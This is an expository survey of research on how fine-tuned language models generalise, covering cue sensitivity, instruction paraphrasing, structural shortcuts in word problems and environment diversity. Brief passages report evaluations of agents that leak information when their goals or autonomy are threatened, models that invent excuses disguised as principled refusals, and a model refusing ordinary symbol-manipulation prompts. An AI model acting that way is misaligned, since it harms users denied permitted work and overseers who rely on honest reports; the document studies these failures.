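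A cue can also change the probability a model assigns to its answer without changing the answer itself. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object and mentions the floor area of the laboratory, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres depending on the version. A computer algebra program confirmed that the changes could not affect the answer to any of the problems. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered all four versions of the kinetic energy problem correctly, but the probability it assigned to the correct answer was 2.8 times lower with the largest floor area than with the smallest.

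The researchers called a model sensitive to a problem if changing the detail lowered the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. The Qwen model was sensitive to 70 of the 140 problems in the main test, and a Llama model of similar size was sensitive to 32. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the answer. In one problem with an answer of 6.928, a distractor of 6.9 cut the probability by a factor of more than 20,000. The results show that checking answers alone can miss a model's reliance on a cue, but they are not evidence of overfitting to the researchers' templates, because the models had not trained on them.

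Developers can also test a model by keeping a prompt's surface pattern and changing its meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using one sentence pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech) for each type of fact. They then replaced key words with antonyms, similar to changing "Where is Paris located?" to "Where is Paris undefined?" The instruction-tuned models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time, almost as often as with the original words. With random words that fitted the same pattern, the rate fell to between 13% and 24%, so the pattern alone was not enough to reliably produce the original answer.

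When the researchers put a fact into the sentence pattern for a different type of fact, accuracy fell from 92–94% to 40–51%. This drop probably overstates the problem, because the researchers had deliberately used neutral wording that indicated only that two things were associated. The pattern was therefore the main clue to whether the model should name, say, a country or a genre. A fairer test would make clear which fact was needed and change only the sentence pattern.

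### Cases where the trained behaviour should not appear

Tests, like training data, need cases where the trained behaviour would be wrong. For a model trained to ask for clarification, these include clear requests such as "What is 1+1?"

Murray and colleagues show why these negative cases matter in their study of the false denials described earlier. They trained models on varying numbers of questions about false and true inventions. Training on fewer false inventions or adding true ones made the models less likely to deny true inventions. But every model correctly denied more than 90% of the false inventions, so all of them would have passed a test that contained only false ones.

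A developer needs to try several wordings of each negative case, because trying only one can miss a problem. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 2+5=7?" 20 times, it wrongly said no every time. It also always said no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Isn't 2+5=7?"

Murray and colleagues built an automated search called SURF because nobody can list every situation in which a behaviour would be wrong. It starts with a description of the unwanted behaviour and a list of prompt features, such as formal language or a demand for a one-word answer. One language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, and another scores how clearly the tested model's replies show the behaviour. The next round is more likely to use features that led to high scores. SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary.

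A companion tool, TURF, searches the training data for the cause by finding the replies most similar to the unwanted one and counting which features their prompts share. In this case, it pointed to formal vocabulary, which was concentrated in the coding datasets. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses were in one coding dataset. This evidence is correlational, so a developer still has to change the data and retrain to confirm the cause, as the researchers did for the inventions.

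The text before a question can also hide a failure. Tülu 3 denied true inventions less often when other exchanges preceded the question, even when those exchanges showed an assistant denying inventions. Developers should therefore test a model with and without the instructions it will have in use.

### Tests over several turns

Some failures appear only in a longer conversation. A model can't change its mind under pressure, for example, until the user has had a chance to push back. Google DeepMind's chat examples were all single requests, mostly for advice on difficult situations, so the team chose four evaluations that each differed from the training data in at least one respect:

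| What the evaluation tests | Turns | Uses tools |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model acting as a therapist confirms a client's delusions | Several | No |
| Whether an agent breaks a rule when under pressure to perform | One | Yes |
| Whether an agent does harm, such as leaking information, when it faces a threat to its goals or autonomy | Several | Yes |
| Whether an auditor can get the model to violate one of its traits | Five | No |

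In the last test, the auditor is a language model that receives one trait and tries to make the tested model violate it. Before each message, it decides whether to increase the pressure, reduce it or try something else. The team also checked that the conversations looked realistic, so the tested model would be less likely to recognise the test.

Training on the chat examples improved results on all four evaluations, with gains from mild to significant. Midtraining improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from the chat examples, while general capabilities stayed mostly the same. The traits therefore carried over to unfamiliar situations, even though the chat examples also taught the model superficial habits.

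Tests of a trained model can mislead. The team's early midtrained models could name the desired traits when asked about good values but did not reliably show them in conversation, so developers can't rely on what a model says about its values. Some models also became worse at using tools because the synthetic data contained no tool calls. Such a model may invent an excuse for not acting, which can look like a principled refusal, so developers also need to check that it can still do the task. A good result with one auditor is limited evidence, since the model may behave differently with an unfamiliar simulated user or a real person.

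## Does varying the wording of instructions make fine-tuned models generalise?

Varying the wording of instructions usually makes a fine-tuned model less dependent on any one phrasing. The developer pairs the training problems with many versions of the instruction that differ in phrasing, formality, length, order of the parts or requested answer format, without changing the correct answers. How much this helps depends on which part of the instruction varies and on whether the model has to read that part to answer correctly.

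### What the variation has to achieve

For the method to work, the wording must tell the model nothing about the answer. If $w$ is the wording and $y$ the correct answer, the training data should satisfy

$$p(y \mid w) = p(y)$$

Using many wordings does not guarantee that a fine-tuned model will generalise. Suppose a developer writes requests to cancel a booking in 20 styles and requests to change a booking in 20 other styles. The model can then always tell the two requests apart by style alone. Choosing each message's style at random from all 40 removes this clue, provided each style appears often enough. If a style appears only twice, both messages will be the same kind of request about half the time, so it is safer to use each style equally often for both kinds of request.

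A single fixed wording also satisfies the equation, because a wording that never changes can't predict anything. But the data then contain no evidence about how to respond to other wordings, so the model's response to them depends on what it learned in pretraining and how much of that it retains after fine-tuning.

Some parts of an instruction should affect the reply. If the instruction asks for the answer in double brackets, the example reply has to use them. If the developer varies the requested format but leaves the replies unchanged, the model learns to ignore the request.

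### Templates and human rephrasings in Minecraft

In *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing*, Jernite, Srinet and colleagues (2019) compared template data with human rewording for an assistant in the building game Minecraft. Their models turned a command such as "go a little to the left" into a tree that specified the action and its details. They wrote 3,900 templates and generated 800,000 training examples from them. They also paid people to rephrase some of the generated commands without changing the meaning, which gave about 30,000 more examples.

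A model trained only on templates got at most 40% of the human rephrasings right. Training only on rephrasings raised this to as much as 65%, and training on both raised it to about 80%. The human wording clearly helped, but the combined set was much larger than the set of rephrasings, so its advantage over them may come partly from size.

The models parsed about 98% of new template commands correctly, but did much worse on commands that people wrote freely. They correctly parsed only 16% to 20% of commands from people who had read a description of the assistant and imagined what they might ask it, and 23% to 47% of commands from people playing the game.

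These people's requests differed from the generated commands in content as well as wording. Players, for example, spent much of their time asking the assistant to build. When the researchers matched the mix of actions in the training data to the mix in the game, without adding new wordings, one model's accuracy on players' commands rose from 26% to 47%. Rephrasing generated commands doesn't add requests that the generator never produces.

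### Models trained with one frozen prompt

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) examined the common claim that SFT memorises its training data while RL generalises. They suspected that models trained with SFT often failed on changed instructions because the instructions in their training data never varied.

One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on 3,981 examples, each pairing a position with the best next move. The prompt always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". For the test, the researchers replaced these names with the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or a mixture of symbols. The Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the original names and none with any of the new ones.

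The model could have failed because it no longer understood the puzzle, or because it kept using the old names. To find out which, the researchers built a "fake" version of the game, in which the prompt gave new names but the game accepted only the old ones. The Qwen model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it was still choosing good moves but ignoring the instruction about how to name them. Early in training, most of its replies had used the new names correctly, so fine-tuning had suppressed an ability the model already had.

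The researchers then gave each training example four random words as names for the moves, and the prompt explained what each word meant. They also tested training on both worked reasoning and answers. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates. The harder puzzles have a larger grid, two boxes or both. Each range covers three tests.

| Training | Original names | New names | Harder puzzles | Fake game |
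|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 19–64% | 93% |
| Answers, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9–53% | 0% |
| Reasoning, fixed names | 100% | 22–80% | 28–57% | 3% |
| Reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 40–74% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 10–36% | 0% |

Varying the names almost completely solved the problem with new names but did not help with harder puzzles, and the Llama model showed the same pattern. Worked reasoning helped with most of the harder puzzles, and combining it with varied names gave the best results overall.

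This experiment does more than paraphrase the instructions, because the correct output changes with the names. A model trained on random names has to use the instruction to get a low loss, whereas a model trained on fixed names can get a low loss without it, as with the "always Y" data described earlier.

In the second task, a card game, variation helped much more with some new card values than with others. The player combines four cards to make 24, and the prompt states what the jack, queen and king are worth. When they were always worth 10 in training, the Qwen model solved 23% of games in which they were worth 5. After training with several other values, such as 8 or 9 for all three, it solved 71%. But when they were worth 12, the same change only raised its success rate from 7% to 9%, and the model also did badly on ordinary cards with numbers above 13. Training on worked reasoning, even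 with fixed values, raised the result for 12 to 85%, so the model probably needed help with the arithmetic rather than with reading the instruction.

The comparison with RL is less conclusive than it looks in the table. The worked reasoning came from a larger Qwen model that the researchers had already trained on each task with RL, so the best supervised method depended on RL too. They also reported results from the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, which probably inflates every method's scores.

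Later work also suggests that the contrast between SFT and RL depends on the data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, SFT generalises to solution methods that are common enough in its training examples, while RL generalises regardless of how the test questions are distributed among the methods. The length of training matters too. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that when models train on long worked reasoning, their performance on other kinds of task drops at first, then rises above the original model's. When Lin and colleagues trained models on answers alone, performance on changed instructions rose briefly and then collapsed.

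### How many different instructions a model needs

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, measured how many instructions a model has to see before it can follow new ones. Each instruction was a rule for replacing the first occurrence of one string of letters with another. For example, "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small transformers from scratch on a million examples split equally among the rules, varied the number of rules, and tested the models on rules that were not in the training data.

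Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised to new ones, even with thousands of examples of each rule, while those trained on at least 1,000 always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. Generalisation appeared abruptly at around 400 rules.

In another version, some rules did not match the text, and the model then had to return the text unchanged. Models trained on too few rules learned this easier behaviour and returned every text unchanged when given a new rule. Varying the share of non-matching examples from 10% to 50% made little difference to the number of rules needed to generalise.

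The figure of 400 is not a general requirement, since other features of the data changed it:

- **Uneven frequencies.** With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell sharply when a few rules supplied most of the examples, because the model rarely saw the others. With 10,000 rules, it could tolerate the imbalance.
- **Similar inputs.** In one test, the researchers varied how often the letters to be replaced occurred in the text. With 500 rules, models trained on a single number of occurrences scored at most 7%. A model trained on texts with 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 occurrences scored 62%.
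- **Similar rules.** Models trained only on rules with a strict pattern, such as each letter repeated several times, did not generalise to less regular rules. Combining three kinds of pattern worked with 5,000 rules but not with 500.

Each of these rules is a different task, so the result concerns how a model learns to follow an instruction it has never seen. This is closer to the case of the renamed moves in Sokoban. The result does not mean that a developer needs 400 paraphrases of one task.

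The models also started with no knowledge of language. A pretrained model can already replace letters, so the researchers had Llama 2 encrypt the replacement as well. With few rules, it again handled only the texts that should stay unchanged. In their follow-up, *Only-IF* (2024), they fine-tuned a Mistral model on 50,000 algebra problems, each with a rule to apply. Training on more rules made it more accurate on new ones, even with fewer examples per rule.

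A test with real coding tasks gave smaller gains. Replacing 2,000 of 20,000 coding examples with general requests from Alpaca raised average accuracy on coding benchmarks from 64.2% to 67.2% for one model and from 65.4% to 68.1% for another. Replacing 5,000 examples erased most or all of the first model's gain and about half of the second's, so adding variety stopped helping once it displaced too many coding examples.

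### When one wording is enough

Fine-tuning on a single instruction can make a model less sensitive to paraphrases. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using the same instruction in all 10,000 examples. Choi then tested them with ten other phrasings and measured how well they ranked passages on a scale from 0 to 1. The sensitivity is the standard deviation of the ten scores:

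| Qwen3 model | Before fine-tuning | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4 billion | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8 billion | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. The largest model was already fairly stable, and neither of its changes was statistically significant. But its results differed significantly between the two training instructions, and a third instruction gave nearly the same result as the detailed one. A Gemma model showed a similar but uncertain difference, and a Mistral model showed no such difference.

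These results are compatible with the failures in Sokoban. All ten phrasings call for the same judgement, so a model that ignores the instruction can still answer correctly, whereas a model that ignores the new names in Sokoban gets every move wrong. Low sensitivity to paraphrases does not show that a model uses its instructions. To test that, a developer needs a separate task in which changing the instruction changes the correct response.

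Measured sensitivity also depends on how answers are scored. On a product-search task, Choi found that fine-tuning seemed to make the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive when it was scored on its written answers. The increase disappeared when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, although average accuracy was almost the same and nearly all the written answers were valid.

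Varied prompts can reduce sensitivity further. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, had ten language models write prompts for each of several reasoning and reading tasks. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, switching at random between prompts every few training steps, and tested it on prompts that they had set aside:

| Training | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
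|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One prompt written by a person | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| One prompt chosen by the best selection method | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| Many prompts | 87.6% | 1.6 points |

As in Choi's smaller models, training with one prompt reduced the spread, but training with many reduced it much more. Training with many prompts also raised average accuracy, so the extra stability did not come from doing equally badly on every prompt.

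### Varying style or topic

Developers who can add only limited variety have to choose what to vary. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) compared varying style with varying topic for intent classification, the task of working out what a user wants. A classifier might label "Can I change my flight?" as a request to change a booking.

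The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to write conversations from definitions of the intents, without any labelled human examples. In some datasets, the prompt also specified the user's writing style, such as formal questions, short keywords, direct commands, slang or aggressive language. In others, it specified details of the topic, such as the destination or the number of travellers. They made 1,000 conversations for each condition and trained two classifiers, one based on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and one on DistilRoBERTa, a smaller and older model. They tested both on a public dataset and on messages from a company's trip-planning service. The table gives accuracy:

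| What varied | Llama, company data | Llama, public data | DistilRoBERTa, company data | DistilRoBERTa, public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | 66.0% | 74.8% | 63.4% | 79.5% |
| Topic | 71.5% | 76.6% | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Style | 75.1% | 78.1% | 66.2% | 81.3% |
| Both | 72.2% | 77.4% | 67.1% | 78.5% |

Varying the style improved accuracy in all four comparisons. Varying the topic helped Llama but made DistilRoBERTa worse by 3 to 4 percentage points. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues suggest that smaller models may not benefit from more varied topics, but they tested only these two models, which differ in more than size. Style mattered more on the company's data, where real customers' messages varied more than those in the public dataset.

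They think varied style helps because it stops the classifier from linking a style to an intent. To test for such links, they used synthetic examples for two intents and human examples for all the others. The average F1 score on those two intents was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when every intent had synthetic examples. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the two intents by the language model's style. A developer who uses synthetic data only to fill rare categories could easily cause the same problem.

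This test shows that classifiers can use style as a shortcut, but it does not fully explain the results in the table. In those experiments, the same language model wrote the examples for every intent, so its general style could not distinguish one intent from another. Classifiers could have used style as a shortcut only if it differed subtly between intents, which the test did not measure. Varied style may also have helped by making the training messages more like those of real users.

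### NVIDIA's prompt variants

NVIDIA applies this method at scale in training its Nemotron models. Its guide to the process, *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, reports that early versions scored 82% on a set of science questions with the instruction "Select the best answer", 78% with "Choose the correct option" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?" The wording changed accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

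The process treats a prompt as three parts: a general instruction, the problem and a request for a particular answer format. The problem stays fixed while the other parts vary:

1. Engineers write five general instructions and ten answer formats, which give 50 starting combinations.
2. A program randomly chooses the sentence type, tone, strictness, level of detail, subject area and order of the parts. These six choices have 3,240 combinations.
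3. A language model rewrites the general instruction and the format request to match, then assembles the prompt.
4. A language model checks whether the request enforces the right format and whether the whole prompt makes sense. About 15% to 20% of the prompts fail.
5. Another program attaches the surviving prompts to existing training problems.

Choosing the features at random before the model writes produces variety more reliably than asking the model for it, since a model given the same request tends to repeat itself. Each answer format also has a search pattern that finds the answer in a reply, so the same prompts can be used for RL.

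In NVIDIA's example of a million training records, 25% use one standard prompt and the rest draw on about 1,000 variants. The company found that too much variety made the model worse with the standard prompt, while too little left it sensitive to changes in the prompt.

Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, the paper on the software behind this process, report that it cut the variation between prompts roughly in half on four benchmarks. The *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) technical report gives the standard deviation of average accuracy across prompts for that model and two others:

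| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

On average, Nemotron's variation is less than half of GPT-OSS's but about the same as Qwen3's. Nemotron is stable by this measure, but the three models differ in far more than their training prompts, so we can't tell from these figures how much of its stability comes from the variants. Measuring that would require training two copies of one model, one with the variants and one without.

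### Where paraphrasing fails

A paraphrase can change the meaning of a request while its answer stays the same, which adds a wrong example to the training set. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained models to rewrite synthetic messages in a more human style, and one of these models changed the user's intent in 7.4% of cases. This figure is approximate because they estimated it with a language model filter that makes mistakes on real messages. Specifying the style when generating the conversation usually worked better than rewriting it afterwards.

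Checking the paraphrases reduces this problem, but the checker may make the same mistakes as the writer. In NVIDIA's published example, the same Qwen model writes the prompts and judges them. Checks can also make the data less varied if they reject unusual phrasings more often than ordinary ones, so the developer should compare the mix of styles before and after filtering.

Paraphrases can also share the habits of the model that wrote them, so a classifier or chat model trained on them may handle many versions of that model's style but still fail on messages from people. Wei, Shu and colleagues used ten models to reduce this risk, although different models often write alike, as described earlier. They split the prompts at random between training and testing, so both sets came from the same ten models. Their results show that the fine-tuned model can handle new prompts from familiar sources.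 A harder test would keep all prompts from some of the ten models out of training, then test on those prompts and on requests written by users.

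## What if the wording varies but the underlying problems do not?

A model trained on many paraphrases can still learn shortcuts based on the structure of the problems, because paraphrasing keeps that structure. Suppose a developer writes 100 arithmetic problems and has a language model reword each one 1,000 times. If every original can be solved with an addition and then a subtraction, using every number mentioned, the same will be true of nearly all of the 100,000 rewordings.

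Write $P(x)$ for a rewording of problem $x$, and $y(x)$ for the correct answer. A valid rewording keeps the answer, so $y(P(x)) = y(x)$. Now take a shortcut $r$ that depends only on features the rewording also keeps, such as the number of steps. Then $r(P(x)) = r(x)$, and therefore

$$r(P(x)) = y(P(x)) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad r(x) = y(x)$$

A shortcut based on a feature that rewording doesn't change will work on every paraphrase if it works on every original, so rewording can't produce a counterexample. The number of rules in a SimpleLogic problem, which helped BERT guess the answer, is one such feature. Some paraphrases reorder sentences, which can change the order of the numbers, but they don't add steps, irrelevant quantities or questions that have no answer.

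### One word problem, three kinds of change

Suppose every problem in a training set has the form of the first one below. A model could then learn to add the first two numbers and subtract the third. The table compares this rule with the correct answer as the problem changes:

| Change | Problem | Correct answer | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maya has 12 apples. She buys 8 more and gives 5 to her brother. How many does she have? | 15 | 15 |
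| New names | Ivan has 12 pears. He buys 8 more and gives 5 to his sister. How many does he have? | 15 | 15 |
| New wording | Maya's kitchen held 12 apples. She came back from the market with another 8, and her brother took 5. How many are left? | 15 | 15 |
| New structure: order of events | Maya gives 5 of her 12 apples to her brother, then buys 8. How many does she have? | 15 | 9 |
| New structure: irrelevant number | Maya has 12 apples, 3 of them green. She buys 8 more and gives 5 to her brother. How many does she have? | 15 | 7 |
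| New structure: different unknown | Maya buys 8 apples and gives 5 to her brother. She now has 15. How many did she have at first? | 12 | −2 |

New names remove any shortcut tied to Maya or apples. A model could still memorise that 12, 8 and 5 give 15, unless the developer changes the numbers too. New wording removes the link between "buys" and addition and between "gives" and subtraction. After both changes, a model could still answer correctly by always adding the first two numbers and subtracting the third, and only changes to the problem's structure would reveal that it relies on this rule.

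Each structural change also removes a different assumption: that the numbers come in a fixed order, that all of them matter, or that the question asks for the final total. Another version, in which Maya buys "some more" apples, removes the assumption that every problem has an answer, because the correct reply is to point out the missing number.

Structural changes also need to vary. If the irrelevant number always describes a colour, a model can learn to skip numbers next to colours, much as BERT apparently learned that passive sentences always mean "no".

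*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) divides solving a word problem into four stages: stripping away the story, choosing the operations, putting in the numbers, and calculating. New names and wording mainly exercise the first stage, and new numbers exercise the last two. A model trained only on problems varied in these ways gets little practice at choosing the operations.

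### Planting a shortcut and counting how often models follow it

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately built structural regularities into training data. They trained small transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. In this example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

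The training data include the worked steps, called a trace. One model reads the whole trace so far whenever it predicts the next token, as in ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The other, a recursive model, opens a separate context for each subproblem, reads only that context, and passes only the answer back. Both models train on the same expressions.

In one construction, every expression has the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a random calculation with the result $z$. For the training data, the researchers chose

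$$Y = (z - z^4) \bmod 10$$

so that the final answer always equalled $z$. If $z$ is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which leaves 1. Y is then 2, and the answer is 3. A model can get this right by doing the sum or by copying the 3 from earlier in the trace. For the test, the researchers chose Y at random. If Y is 6, the correct answer is 7, but a model that copies $z$ still answers 3. The calculation inside Z varies from example to example, so the training set looks diverse even though the same relationship holds throughout.

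They built six such signals and tested each on 300 expressions in which the signal no longer matched the answer. The shortcut rate is the share of these expressions for which the full-trace model gave the signal as its answer:

| Signal that matched the answer in training | Full-trace accuracy | Shortcut rate | Recursive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value from deep in the calculation | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
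| A number used in a step whose result is discarded | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| The sum of the first three intermediate results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| The sum of the last three intermediate results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| The sum of the positions where a result was zero | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer is at an even or odd position | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

On new expressions where the signal still matched, the full-trace model scored at least 99.7% in every case. A model that guessed digits at random would match the signal about 10% of the time in the first five rows. The high shortcut rates therefore show that the model had mostly learned the planted rule and was not just failing on unfamiliar input.

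The recursive model did better because it read only $\Pi(x)$, the part of trace $x$ that belongs to the current subproblem, and the signal was outside that part. The correct next token depends only on $\Pi(x)$, and so does any rule the recursive model can learn. So if it handles a subproblem correctly in training, it will handle the same subproblem correctly inside any other expression.

Yang and colleagues prove that the full-trace model can also represent this rule, with only a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. But if learning favours the shortest rule that fits the data, the model may learn one that uses the rest of the trace. They also prove that when such a rule is shorter than every fitting rule based on $\Pi(x)$ alone, it must fail on some training subproblem shown by itself. Otherwise, the same rule applied to $\Pi(x)$ would fit the data, contradicting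 the assumption that every such rule is longer. Real training doesn't search for the shortest rule exactly, but the experiments agree with the prediction.

The number of steps can be a regular pattern in the training data even when nobody put it there deliberately. In another experiment, the researchers trained both models on traces of up to 595 tokens. On traces 25% to 50% longer, the full-trace model scored 24.5% and the recursive model 99.3%. On traces more than five times as long, the scores were 9.7% and 76.4%. Part of the recursive model's drop came from individual subproblems longer than any in training.

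Hiding context works only if the developer knows which parts are irrelevant. In the word problem about green apples, deciding which number to ignore is part of the task. The signal must also be absent from the context that remains. Yang and colleagues excluded a version of the first construction in which the visible numbers revealed $z$, because the recursive model could learn the shortcut from those numbers.

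### GSM-Symbolic and the models of 2024

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate surface changes from structural ones when testing language models. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They then made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that affected the answer. In a question about the price of a phone call, for instance, one added clause lowers the price after 25 minutes and another gives a discount on large bills.

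A separate set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the accuracy of four of the 25 models:

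| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers, and adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect than either. Extra clauses also hurt the small models badly, but they make the questions harder, so those drops don't come only from unfamiliar structure.

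Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems they generated from 50 templates, each with one extra clause. The model's accuracy improved slightly on other templates with one extra clause but fell on problems with two. Training on about 200 versions of each template had not taught it to handle a second extra clause.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Later work weakens part of their case. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models on the new names and numbers, and found a statistically significant change in accuracy in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. After accounting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight, so harder arithmetic probably caused some of the reported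 drop. They did not retest the extra or irrelevant clauses, where the drops were largest.

Qu and Gomes studied how an irrelevant clause causes errors in Llama 3.3 70B. They ran the model on a problem with a misleading clause and replaced its internal representation of the problem with one from a version with a harmless clause. Making the replacement at layers up to 22 of 80 fully restored the probability of the correct answer. By layer 36, it had almost no effect because the model had already selected the wrong operations.

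They then doubled the output of 134 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that counteracted the wrong plan. This corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for randomly chosen heads. The model seems to follow an orderly procedure for solving word problems rather than only matching patterns, but its reasoning isn't dependable because the misleading clause disrupts the stage that chooses the operations.

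### How newer models respond

Rewording problems now lowers the best models' scores only slightly. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports drops of less than 1% for GPT-5 and 3.27% for two Claude models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to the text of competition problems, such as writing it in a winding path. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by about half for two open models. Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, but it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

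These tests mostly change how a problem looks. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, also made some problems unanswerable. Golsefid built 4,473 tests from the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic and ran them on four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models handled rewording, spelling errors and new layouts well. But all four did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, computing an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They reliably detected missing information, so training on one kind of unanswerable question may not prepare a model for another. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

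A model that is highly accurate on familiar examples may not be robust. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each predicted program behaviour with about 99% accuracy. On altered versions of the examples, GPT-5.2's score fell by 19.5 percentage points, while Gemini's barely changed.

A random sample of variants can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched each template for the names and numbers that were hardest for a given model. Performance dropped by up to five times as much as with random sampling, in models mostly from 2024. Fine-tuning on the harder variants improved robustness more consistently than fine-tuning on easier ones. Choosing variants well can therefore help even when the problem structure stays fixed, though it can't add structures that the templates lack.

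### Domain randomisation in robotics

Robotics researchers faced this problem before developers of language models did. Training a robot in a simulator is cheaper and safer than training it in the real world. But if the simulated floor always has the same friction, the control program can learn movements that work only at that value, and the robot may slip on a real floor. Making the simulator more accurate helps, but some error always remains.

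Domain randomisation varies the simulator instead. Before each trial, a program draws new values for properties such as friction, weight, lighting and camera position. If $\xi$ stands for one set of values and $R(\pi, \xi)$ for how well the control program $\pi$ performs under them, training looks for the program that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[R(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

where $p(\xi)$ is the distribution of simulated conditions. With a wide enough range, reality looks like one more variation. OpenAI used the method in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn a block, varying friction and the block's appearance, among other properties.

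Changing the block's colour is like rewording a problem, since the right movement stays the same, while changing the friction is closer to changing the problem's structure, because the right movement may differ. A control program with memory can learn to estimate the friction from how the block moves and adjust its grip.

The method covers only the properties that someone chose to vary. If the real hand has a loose joint and the simulator has no setting for that, a wider range of friction may not help. Too wide a range can also make the task harder to learn or produce overly cautious movements.

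### Training in more environments

For language models that use tools, the equivalent of a new simulator is a new environment, the program that determines which actions a model can take, how those actions change the situation, and which outcomes earn a reward. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey these environments in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* and describe a trend towards training in a wider range of them. They also note that researchers have done little to measure how diverse environments are. Scores like the one for structural diversity described earlier measure only the diversity of text.

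A developer can add tasks within one environment or add environments with different rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that more tasks in one environment improve performance under its rules but generally don't teach a model to adapt to new ones. For example, a thousand bookings in one simulated airline system may all follow the same refund policy. Adding tool definitions to safety training, which a later section covers, is a smaller change to the setting in which a model acts.

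*RLVE* (2025) tested this using environments that can each generate unlimited problems procedurally. The researchers trained four models on larger and smaller collections of environments, using the same setup each time, and tested them on 50 environments left out of training. All four models did better when trained on more environments, even though the smaller collections could also supply unlimited problems.

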